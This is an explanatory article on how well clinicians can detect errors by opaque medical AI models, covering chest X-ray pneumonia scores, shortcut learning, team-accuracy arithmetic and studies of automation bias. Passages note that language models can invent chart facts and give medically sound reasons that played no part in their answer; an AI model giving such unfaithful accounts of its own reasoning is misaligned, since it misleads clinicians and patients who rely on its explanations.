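# Can clinicians catch the errors of AI models they can question but not see inside?

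## What clinicians can ask of a model and what stays hidden

Hospitals and fertility clinics use AI models to read scans, predict which patients will soon deteriorate, rank embryos and answer questions about treatment. Many of these models are opaque, meaning that their users cannot see how they turn an input into an output. Clinicians still make the decisions, and part of their job is to notice when a model is wrong. How well they can do that depends partly on what they can find out about each output.

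Suppose an emergency doctor is treating a 74-year-old man who is short of breath. A technician X-rays his chest in bed with a portable machine, and the hospital's image-reading model labels the film as pneumonia, with a score of 0.87. The doctor disagrees because the man has no fever, his ankles are swollen, and the haze over both lungs looks to her like fluid backing up from a failing heart. Doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics and heart failure with drugs that make the body shed water. No radiologist will be on site until morning.

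She may not be able to settle the question by reading the film herself. In *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a radiology resident and a board-certified radiologist read the same chest films and agreed fairly well on most findings. The exceptions included fluid in the lungs (pulmonary oedema) and real cases of pneumonia, the two diagnoses she is trying to tell apart.

### The systems in use

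Her model is an image reader, which takes in an X-ray, a scan or a video and returns a label, a score or a marked region. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by the end of 2025. Radiology accounted for 77.5% of the authorisations from 2023 to 2025. Lee and Youn point out that an authorised device is not necessarily in use.

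Risk scores turn vital signs, laboratory results and diagnoses from the medical record into a number or an alert, for instance for sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. Embryo scores help embryologists choose which embryo to transfer in IVF. According to *Contemporary Approaches Towards the Optimization of Embryo Implantation*, they usually use time-lapse images or video, sometimes with data on the sperm and egg. Commercial products include iDAScore, KIDScore and CHLOE Blast. Language models take typed questions or case notes and return prose. Of these systems, only they accept follow-up questions in ordinary words.

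What a clinician sees also depends on how the hospital arranges the work. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and grouped the arrangements into three types: the model assists or acts as a second reader, it sorts and allocates cases, or it proposes an output that a person verifies. A doctor who reads every film can disagree with the model about any of them, but when the model sorts the queue, a film it wrongly ranks as normal may wait for hours before anyone reads it.

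Many clinicians now use AI, though much of that use is outside diagnosis. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 72% of physicians reported using AI in their practice. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, while 17% used AI to assist diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. In an Elsevier survey of 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries, conducted between December 2025 and February 2026, 49% used AI tools for work and 37% called such tools trustworthy (Business Standard, *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance*). *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* (Chang, 2026) reports that use of any AI among IVF professionals rose from 24.8% in 2022 to 53.2% in 2025.

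Use of language models is growing fastest. OpenEvidence, an AI clinical information service, went from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (October 2026). About 52% of the queries were about clinical decisions, mostly treatment and management, and 13.9% about diagnosis.

### Three levels of access

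At the lowest level, the doctor sees **only the output**. Such a system is called an opaque model. Rudin (2018) explains in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a model can be opaque because its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. A short formula that a company will not publish is therefore as opaque to its users as a neural network with millions of parameters.

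The doctor cannot tell from "pneumonia, 0.87" whether the score came from the haze, the size of the heart or some sign that the film was taken in bed. She also cannot be sure that it means an 87% chance of pneumonia. It does only if the model is calibrated, so that 87% of the films with that score show pneumonia. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained pneumonia models on films from some hospitals and tested them on films from others. A well-calibrated model has a slope of 1 on a plot of actual against predicted frequency. The slopes for their models ranged from 0.047 to 10.4, depending on which hospitals supplied the training and test films.

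At the next level up, the clinician has **an output that she can question, or that comes with an explanation**. Such questioning is called interrogation, which means testing a model from outside by asking for reasons, challenging it, changing the input or comparing its answer with other evidence. The term comes from *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022), a field study of radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital. The AI tools there often contradicted the radiologist's first judgment and gave no reasons. Radiologists who diagnosed lung cancer worked out how the tool's result related to their own reading, and regularly used it in their final decision. Those who assessed breast cancer or bone age either ignored the tool or accepted its result without much reflection. Interrogation is therefore possible even when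 the model gives only an answer, but it took the lung cancer group a good deal of time when they were already overloaded.

A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. For an X-ray, it is usually a heat map, a coloured overlay on the regions that most influenced the result. If the map highlights haze in the lower part of both lungs, the doctor has some reason to think that the letters printed in the corner of the film did not drive the score. She still does not know whether the model identified the haze as infection or would have given the same answer for any haze. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a husky produces essentially the same heat map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Rudin also argues that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model itself, so any simpler account must be wrong somewhere,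 and the user cannot tell where.

That argument does not settle whether explanations help in practice, and the results since then are mixed. Of the 53 studies in Strong and colleagues' review that dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported better interpretability and diagnostic accuracy. In 22, including some of the same studies, some formats added mental load or led clinicians to rely on the model too much.

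With a language model, the doctor could type in the findings, ask why it favours pneumonia, and object that the man has no fever. The model would give reasons and might change its answer. But the same system also generates those reasons, and they may be medically sound yet have played no part in producing the original answer, in which case the explanation is not faithful.

Changing the input is a stricter test. Cooke and colleagues took real chest films with no abnormal finding, used an image generator to add a single disease to each, and ran existing models on both versions. If a model responded only to signs of pneumonia, its pneumonia score should have stayed about the same when they added a different disease. None of the models they tested passed. ElixrB's scores for pneumonia and oedema were the most easily moved, rising by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ was affected least, but adding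 a lung mass still raised its scores for every other finding. The edits were imperfect, since a request for oedema usually produced an enlarged heart as well. Even so, the result gives the emergency doctor reason to suspect that fluid from heart failure may have raised the pneumonia score. She has no image generator at the bedside, so the manufacturer or the hospital must do this kind of test before she sees the patient.

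At the highest level, she has **a model whose steps she can read**. Designers constrain the form of an interpretable model so that a person can follow its actual steps from input to output. For example, a pneumonia score might add points for age, temperature, breathing rate and oxygen level. If the doctor sees two points for a temperature of 39.1 but the thermometer reads 37.1, she has found the error. She can also see what the score leaves out, such as swollen ankles. Rudin makes the same point about COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS does not account for how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. The omission would be hard to miss if they could see the formula.

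Images are harder because pixels are not named features that a person could add up. For complex domains, Rudin suggests one design that reasons from past cases. A pneumonia model of this type might show the doctor the past X-ray most similar to the current one, and the doctor could then judge whether the similarity is medically relevant. Steps that a doctor can read may still be wrong. If the designers gave fever too many points, the doctor will see the points but may have no reason to doubt them.

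### Kinds of error, and what would reveal them

More access does not help equally with every mistake. The table sorts model errors by the evidence that would expose them.

| Kind of error | How it could arise in the pneumonia case | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Random miss | The model misjudges this film, though it gets most similar films right | Another reader or another test on the same patient |
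| Shortcut | The score reflects the portable machine, which hospitals use for sicker patients | Changing that feature and running the model again; results from a different hospital |
| Unfamiliar type of patient | The man has old lung scarring that hardly occurs in the training data | Accuracy figures for patients like him |
| Wrong input | The film belongs to the patient in the next bed | Comparing the input with the patient |
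| Invented fact | A language model cites a fever that nobody recorded | Looking in the chart or the cited source |
| Omission | The answer covers pneumonia and never mentions the heart | A full assessment that does not start from the model's answer |

Shortcuts are features that predict the answer in the training data but have no medical bearing on it, and they are the hardest to catch from a single case. Zech and colleagues showed how one arises by pooling films from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% were labelled as pneumonia, with films from the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% were. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen film with pneumonia above a randomly chosen film without it; guessing gives 0.5. Ranking the pooled films by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A neural network could identify the hospital from the image more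 than 99.9% of the time, so a pneumonia model could use that information too. The model they trained on the pooled films scored 0.931 on new films from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on films from Indiana.

They then tested the cause directly by choosing films so that the two hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia. The model did about as well in Indiana as where it was trained. When the rates differed tenfold, its results improved where it was trained but not in Indiana.

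Later work suggests that other models have the same problem. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020) found that models for detecting COVID-19 lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Cooke and colleagues' 2026 experiment found that newer models also use one disease as a stand-in for another. A doctor who uses such a model one patient at a time sees plausible scores, and most of them are right.

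Weak performance can go unnoticed in the same way. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) describes a sepsis model already in hospital use that reached an AUC of only 0.63 when outside researchers tested it. Sánchez argues that clinicians can recognise an output that flatly contradicts the patient in front of them, but that routine use of this model had not exposed its decline across patients as a group. The accuracy of embryo scores also varies with the patient's age. Chang cites an AUC of 0.596 for women under 35, not far above guessing, and 0.768 for women of 43 and over. An embryologist who sees only the score cannot tell which level of accuracy applies.

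The more entries a form has, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries. If typists get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of 130-entry forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). Rudin uses this example to argue for models with few inputs. In a hospital, clinicians can often catch such errors easily by comparing the data with the patient.

Language models typically err by inventing facts or omitting them. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (2026) warns that fluent, well-structured recommendations can hide severe omissions and false statements about drugs. A doctor can look up an invented fact, but she will notice an omission only if she already had the missing item in mind.

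### Four steps to a correction

To correct a model's error, a clinician has to suspect it, check it, reach the right answer and act on it. Her catch rate is the share of the model's wrong recommendations that she replaces with the right answer. If, for illustration, she succeeded at each step 80% of the time after completing the ones before it, her catch rate would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. A competent doctor could therefore leave more than half of the errors uncorrected without being bad at any one step.

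To **suspect** an error, clinicians need their own opinion of the case. Sánchez recommends forming it before looking at the output, which would also give some protection against automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice and discount evidence against it. The emergency doctor formed hers by examining the man. The Harvard-led study found that OpenEvidence users often ask about treatments outside their own specialty, where they are less likely to suspect a wrong answer.

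Checking a model's answer takes evidence that does not come from the model. *When the Diaphragm Deceives* (2026) is a case report about a chest film that no radiologist had read. The AI flagged a collection of fluid beneath the lung, where it is easy to mistake for the diaphragm, and an ultrasound scan confirmed it. A doctor who overrules a correct model on instinct makes the patient's treatment worse. Her wrongful override rate is the share of the model's correct recommendations that she replaces with a wrong answer. Any method that makes clinicians more suspicious can raise this rate along with the rate at which they catch the model's errors.

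Clinicians who reject a model's wrong answer still have to find the right one. If the doctor rules out pneumonia, she still has to work out that heart failure is making her patient short of breath. A heat map or a readable score may help her reject the model's answer without suggesting another. An ultrasound scan of the heart could help her rule out pneumonia and identify heart failure.

**Acting** on the answer means changing the patient's care. The doctor may be fairly sure the patient has heart failure and still add antibiotics, because the pneumonia label is in the record and she would have to justify ignoring it if she were wrong.

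## When a clinician and a model together do better than the model alone

A hospital could save the emergency doctor's time by treating every patient according to the model's label. Asking her to review the label makes sense only if the two together are right more often than the model alone, or if their mistakes do less harm. That depends on how often the model is right, how often she catches its errors, and how often she overrides a correct label.

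### The arithmetic

Call the model's accuracy a, the catch rate c and the wrongful override rate u. The final decision is right if the model was right and the clinician kept its answer, or if the model was wrong and she replaced its answer with the right one. The accuracy of the team, T, is therefore:

T = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)c

Suppose a model with an accuracy of 0.90 labels 1,000 films, 900 correctly and 100 wrongly. A clinician with a catch rate of 0.40 corrects 40 of the wrong labels. If her wrongful override rate (u) is 0.05, she also replaces 45 correct labels with wrong ones. The team gets 895 films right (T = 0.895), five fewer than the model alone. If she lowers u to 0.02 with the same catch rate, she wrongly overrides only 18 correct labels and the team gets 922 films right.

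A clinician and a model together do better than the model alone when the clinician corrects more errors than she introduces. If a is the model's accuracy, c is the share of its wrong answers that she corrects, and u is the share of its right answers that she changes to wrong ones, this happens when c/u is greater than a/(1 − a). The second fraction is the number of right answers the model gives for every wrong one, and it rises steeply as models improve, from 9 at 90% accuracy to 99 at 99%.

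| Model accuracy | Wrong answers per 1,000 | c/u must exceed | Wrongful override rate at which a 40% catch rate only breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 4 | 10% |
| 90% | 100 | 9 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 50 | 19 | 2.1% |
| 98% | 20 | 49 | 0.8% |
| 99% | 10 | 99 | 0.4% |

A model that is 98% accurate gets 20 of every 1,000 cases wrong. A clinician who catches 40% of those errors corrects eight, so she improves on the model only if she wrongly overrides fewer than eight of its 980 correct answers. Even if she caught every error, she would do more harm than good by overriding more than about 2% of the correct answers. Perfect oversight would add only two percentage points of accuracy, and she would see a wrong answer only once in 50 cases. The remaining errors may be on films that people also find hard, in which case her catch rate would fall as the model improved.

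A clinician could also ignore the model and read every film herself. Suppose the question is yes or no, her accuracy is h, and her mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Then c = h and u = 1 − h, and the formula gives T = h, whatever the model's accuracy. A clinician who is less accurate than the model can therefore improve on it only by choosing well when to override it.

A clinician can choose which cases to review by looking for groups of patients on whom the model does badly. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients have old lung scarring, and the model is right for only 60 of them. In that group, c/u has to exceed only 1.5 for review to help. The clinician with c = 0.40 and u = 0.05, who made the team worse when she reviewed everyone, would correct 16 errors here and introduce three. To choose this group, though, she has to know that the model does badly on patients with scarring.

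The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) estimated from radiologists' treatment decisions that, at the median, they gave a false alarm half the weight of a missed finding. Multiplying a/(1 − a) by the ratio of the harm of a wrongful override to the harm of an uncorrected model error adjusts the formula for this difference.

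In the first example c/u was 8, just short of the 9 required. If every error the clinician catches is a missed disease and every wrongful override causes a false alarm, the threshold drops to 4.5 and her review is worthwhile. If she mostly dismisses the model's alarms, and misses disease when she is wrong, the threshold rises to 18. With the same two rates, her review can therefore help or harm patients, depending on which kinds of error she catches and which she introduces.

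### Pooled results from many experiments

Few experiments report c and u, but many report the accuracy of people alone, of the model alone and of the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 such experiments, dating from 2020 to mid-2023, in medicine and many other fields. It used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations so that results on different scales can be combined. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

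The average includes both gains and losses. In experiments where people were more accurate than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but where the AI was more accurate, adding a person lowered performance (g = −0.54). Combinations also did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone on tasks where people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), as they do in most diagnostic studies. On tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive but too uncertain to rule out zero.

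Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which people improved on an AI's accuracy at one task and reduced it at another. The AI was 73% accurate at both. In classifying photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors (63%). In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they must have replaced at least four of every 73 correct AI answers with wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, but they did not test this directly, and the results varied a great deal between experiments.

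Nearly all of those experiments predate the current language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers from all fields, and found the same pattern. People did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but in the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, the combination again did worse on average than the better of the two (g = −0.35). AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

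Strong and colleagues found 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, and only 36 of them also reported how the AI did by itself. A positive result in the other 31 shows that AI helped the clinicians, but the AI alone might have done better still. Strong and colleagues also cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which a clinician and an AI together seldom outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

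Clinicians with AI may not do better even than clinicians alone. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2026), a meta-analysis of studies on a layered form of breast X-ray, found no significant improvement when radiologists, junior or senior, used AI. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (2026) found that junior clinicians with AI were still less accurate than senior clinicians with AI, after adjusting for the type of scan.

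### How radiologists combined the model's reading with their own

A pooled average cannot show why a good model fails to help. Agarwal and colleagues came closer to an explanation by recording how each radiologist's opinion changed when the model's prediction was on the screen. They first released the results as a working paper in July 2023 and have revised them since.

In one study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past Stanford patients. The model was CheXpert, a 2019 image reader that gives a probability for each finding. Radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the model's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. They moved a slider to show how likely they thought each finding was, and said whether they would treat it or follow it up.

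Most of the radiologists read each case once. A group of 33 read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so they would forget the earlier reading. Another 35 read 50 cases without the model and then again with it. Many findings on a chest film have no definitive test, so five chest specialists supplied the reference answers, and "accuracy" here means agreement with them.

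The model alone had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that an ideal combination of the model's prediction and the radiologist's own reading would reach 0.88. When the radiologists could see the model's predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to them, but on average came no closer to the reference answers. Giving the radiologists the clinical history, by contrast, cut their average error by 4%.

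To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to the estimates that each radiologist gave for the same patient with and without the model:

log(final odds) = b × (evidence from the model) + d × log(odds from own reading)

The model's evidence is the logarithm of how much more likely its score is when the finding is present than when it is absent. A radiologist who combined the two sources correctly would have b = 1 and d = 1, provided that the model's evidence included only what it added to her own reading. The best-fitting values were b = 0.26 for the model's evidence and d = 0.88 for the radiologist's own reading.

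Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, and the model's score is ten times as likely in a patient with pneumonia as in one without. If the two readings were independent, she should raise her estimate to 71%. With the estimated weights, she raises it only to 35%. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports the same tendency in a reanalysis of these data and in a separate experiment.

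Agarwal and colleagues prove that if a radiologist weighs her own evidence correctly, giving the model too little weight would waste some of its value but could not by itself make her decisions worse. The damage came from radiologists behaving as if the model's reading were entirely separate evidence. The two readings overlap because they are based on the same film.

If a finding occurs in 10% of patients, a model score of 30% seems to support it. But if a radiologist has already seen a strong shadow and thinks the finding 70% likely, the same score should make her less confident, because the model would normally score such a shadow higher. If she treats the score as separate evidence, she will wrongly become more confident.

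Agarwal and colleagues estimated that such overlap would push radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, seeing the model's prediction moved their answers about 4 points further from the reference answer, on a scale of 0 to 100. In another 25.1%, where radiologists were likely to move the right way without going too far, their answers came 9.5 points closer. In the remaining 52.4%, they were at risk of overshooting and their answers ended up about 3 points further away, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out across all readings.

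The results also indicate when radiologists can improve on this model. When the model gave a probability near zero, seeing it made radiologists more accurate, but the model alone was more accurate still. When the probability was in the middle range, radiologists were more accurate than the model, and seeing its prediction made them less accurate. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the model or to an unassisted radiologist, an approach discussed in a later section.

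CheXpert is an old model, and the radiologists saw only its probabilities, with no explanation. A newer model might be more accurate, but radiologists would still be looking at the same film as the model and would have to allow for the overlap between its evidence and their own.

### Differences between radiologists

About half of the radiologists (48%) did better with the model on the two broad findings that Agarwal and colleagues studied most closely. A hospital might want to identify these radiologists in advance. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to do so in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, which covered 140 participants in the same experiment and 15 findings.

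On a scale of 0 to 100, AI assistance reduced the average error of the radiologist it helped most by 1.4 points and increased that of the radiologist it hurt most by 1.3 points. Those are fairly large changes, given that unassisted errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. On the simpler question of whether a film was abnormal, the effects ranged from an improvement of 5.6 points to a worsening of 8.9 points.

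Years of experience, training in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. Neither did their accuracy without the model. Yu and colleagues measured unassisted accuracy and the benefit from AI on different patients, because a radiologist who happens to read a film badly the first time will probably do better the second time, with or without AI. When they used the same patients for both measures, weaker radiologists falsely appeared to gain more.

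The model's accuracy mattered more. When its probability was within 20 points of the reference, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by 16.8 points. The size of that increase is uncertain because it comes from only 371 readings, compared with 176,130 in the first group, but intermediate model errors also raised radiologists' error, by smaller amounts. Radiologists gave the model little weight on average, but this did not protect them when it was badly wrong.

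In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reexamined all 227 radiologists. Across the 15 findings, they agreed with the experts 90.09% of the time without the model and 90.61% with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence was closer to their actual accuracy gained more from the model, so this trait may help predict who benefits. Among those whose confidence matched their accuracy similarly well, the less accurate gained more. Both links were modest, and neither was statistically significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists meant to match Yu and colleagues' sample. A doctor who knows how often she is right may be better at deciding when to defer to the model, but this is weak evidence for choosing who should use one.

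Radiologists in daily practice differ at least as much. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as it introduced an AI tool for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Over more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with 84% of the tool's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. Some rejected half of the positive results, while others accepted nearly all of them. Overall, radiologists rejected 30% of positive results at first and 12% by the second year.

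That fall could be good, if radiologists stopped overruling correct alerts (which would lower u), or bad, if they stopped questioning wrong ones (which would lower c). For example, if 20 of every 100 alerts were false, radiologists who rejected only 12 of the 100 could catch at most 60% of the false ones. Patient mortality did not change, but it is too blunt a measure to show which happened. To measure c and u, researchers need to know which of the model's answers are wrong, and the simplest way to know is to plant the errors.

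## Why clinicians follow wrong advice, and how often

Researchers measure how often clinicians follow wrong advice by deliberately planting errors in the advice they give them. They do this in vignette studies, where clinicians decide on written or simulated cases rather than their own patients. Acting on wrong advice is called a commission error. The emergency doctor would make one if she gave her patient, who had heart failure, antibiotics because the model had labelled his film as pneumonia. If the model had marked the film as normal and she had looked no further, she would have made an omission error, which means missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

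Researchers attribute clinicians' acceptance of wrong advice to automation bias, which they first described in aviation. Despite the name, it is unclear whether people defer to machines in particular, since a colleague's wrong advice might mislead them just as easily.

### How advice changes a judgment

Suppose the emergency doctor had opened the film with "pneumonia" already on the screen, before she examined the man. The label would act as an anchor, a first piece of information that biases later judgments towards it whether or not it is accurate. She would look for haze that fits an infection and find some. She might ask about a cough and never look at his ankles. Accepting the label would take no effort, whereas to rule out pneumonia she would have to find an ultrasound machine and scan his heart.

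Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Do as AI say* that doctors in their experiment may have followed wrong advice about chest X-rays because they anchored on it and then looked for evidence to confirm it. Wrong advice greatly reduced diagnostic accuracy on two films where the doctors needed to check behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, which people reading X-rays often overlook. Doctors who already have an answer have less reason to search those areas.

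Psychologists measure the pull of a suggestion as the weight of advice:

w = (F − I) / (A − I)

Here I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. If a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, then sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 40%, the advice has a weight of 0.5.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied this task with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. Each expert estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with help from an AI model. It was a working model with realistic faults, highly accurate on about half of the images and often wrong about cells in the rest. In both rounds, the experts judged half of the images against a 10-second countdown.

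In a regression, the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimate 0.44. The countdown changed these weights to 0.50 and 0.48, as one would expect if checking takes effort and people do less of it when short of time.

Giving advice a weight of about one half is sensible if the advice and the person's own estimate are independent and equally good. The bias is in giving bad advice more weight than it deserves. The experts gave the AI's poorer estimates less weight but still moved towards them.

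Some advice is also harder to check. Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram just by looking at the marked spot, while checking a diagnosis in fluent prose takes about as much reasoning as reaching one from scratch. That would make language models' errors harder to catch, though Sánchez presents this as an untested hypothesis.

### Separating bias from ordinary mistakes

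A clinician who gives the same wrong answer as a model might have given it anyway. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (October 2026), a simulation with trainees in breast imaging, counts every answer that matches a wrong suggestion as automation bias. Suppose a trainee reading 100 films on her own would make the same error as the model on 30 of them. When she sees the model's answers, she makes the same error on those 30 and on 15 more. This method would count 45 cases of bias, although the advice caused only 15.

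Recording the clinician's own answer first avoids the problem. Rosbach and colleagues checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a sample needs for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 judgments made with AI, the expert switched to the AI's side of this threshold after giving an estimate on the other side two weeks earlier. The AI was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38. Wrong advice therefore overturned a correct first judgment in about 7% of the 560 judgments, within the 6% to 11% range that an earlier review found in other specialties.

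Some of those 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. People who estimate the same image twice often give two different numbers, and an expert whose first estimate was close to 25% could easily land on the other side of it the second time. Rosbach and colleagues did not have anyone repeat the task without AI, so they could not tell how many of the changes would have happened anyway. The AI also made the estimates more accurate on average. When there was no countdown, the typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with the AI's help.

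Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) left less room for chance in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, which drew on 5,352 judgments from 223 dermatologists. In an online study in 2023, each dermatologist assessed 24 images of skin lesions. For each image, they moved a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malignant", saw the AI's advice, and could then move the slider again. They knew that the AI was right about 80% of the time, but not that it was wrong on exactly five images, or which ones.

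| First answer | AI's advice | Judgments | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 (99.8%) |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 (85.6%) |
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 (10.0%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 (0.5%) |

When doctors had the right answer and then received wrong advice, they switched to a wrong answer in 82 of 569 cases, or 14%. Rosbach and colleagues reported these switches as a share of all judgments, which is only 1.5%. The 14% is more useful to a hospital because it shows the risk when the model is wrong and the doctor was right.

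The dermatologists ended with the right answer on 490 of the 1,115 occasions when the AI was wrong, a catch rate of 44%. In all but three of those 490, they had been right before seeing the advice and kept their answer. They had initially been right on 51% of the 1,115 occasions, so the wrong advice lowered their accuracy by seven percentage points.

The dermatologists were much worse at accepting correct advice. They gave a wrong final answer on 1,251 of the 4,237 occasions when the AI was right (a wrongful override rate of 30%), nearly always by keeping a wrong first answer. Overall, their accuracy rose by one percentage point to 65%, while the AI alone was right on 79% of the images. Küper and colleagues counted answers near the middle of the slider as wrong, which makes the dermatologists look somewhat worse than a plain choice between benign and malignant would have.

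These dermatologists largely ignored the AI, while the pathology experts moved almost halfway toward its answers. Timing may be part of the reason. The dermatologists had committed to an answer moments before the advice appeared, while the pathology experts had given theirs two weeks earlier and had probably forgotten it. Counting cells by eye is also notoriously unreliable, and people who know that may be more willing to take help.

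### Planted errors on scans and X-rays

The largest effects come from an experiment in which radiologists saw the advice before giving their own assessment. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. There was no AI, and the researchers chose the suggestions. They made the first ten correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

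Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. The very experienced group was thus more than twice as likely as the inexperienced group to choose correctly when the suggestion was wrong, but all three groups rejected correct suggestions at similar rates, roughly 18% to 20%.

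Gaube and colleagues tested 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight cases that came with written advice, which was wrong in two of them. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower among the radiologists and 38 points lower among the other doctors.

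Among the radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, and another 28% resisted it both times. Gaube and colleagues took this variation as a sign that some doctors are consistently susceptible, but two pieces of wrong advice per person are too few to show that. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of resisting each piece, about 25% would have failed both times and 25% would have resisted both times. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted who would be misled.

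The next table compares the three studies. The rates for Gaube and colleagues are approximate because they have to be calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Clinicians | Study | Advice that was wrong | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | Dratsch and colleagues | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | Dratsch and colleagues | 30% | 25% | 19% |
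| Very experienced radiologists | Dratsch and colleagues | 30% | 46% | 18% |
| Radiologists | Gaube and colleagues | 25% | about 50% | about 10% |
| Internal and emergency medicine doctors | Gaube and colleagues | 25% | about 38% | about 25% |
| Dermatologists | Küper and colleagues | 21% | 44% | 30% |

No group caught much more than half of the errors. Only the very experienced mammogram readers and Gaube's radiologists were more accurate than the advice itself, because they caught more errors than they introduced by overriding correct advice. The other four groups would have scored higher by accepting every suggestion, even though between a fifth and a third of them were wrong.

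These rates may not carry over to a hospital. The researchers chose which cases to get wrong, and a planted error may be easier or harder to spot than one a real model makes. Planted errors are also far more frequent. Participants who see a mistake in every third or fourth case may become wary and catch more errors than they would with a good model that rarely makes them. But carelessness in an online experiment harms no one, and doctors may check more thoroughly when a patient is waiting. We can't tell from these experiments which effect is larger.

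*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) found that false alarms also affected less experienced readers more. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI marks and rated how strongly they suspected an aneurysm, a bulge in the wall of an artery. Some marks pointed at harmless variations in the blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI marks, but in only seven with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. The evidence is thin, with 30 readings per group, but it compares the same readers with and without the marks and shows that the false alarms changed their judgments.

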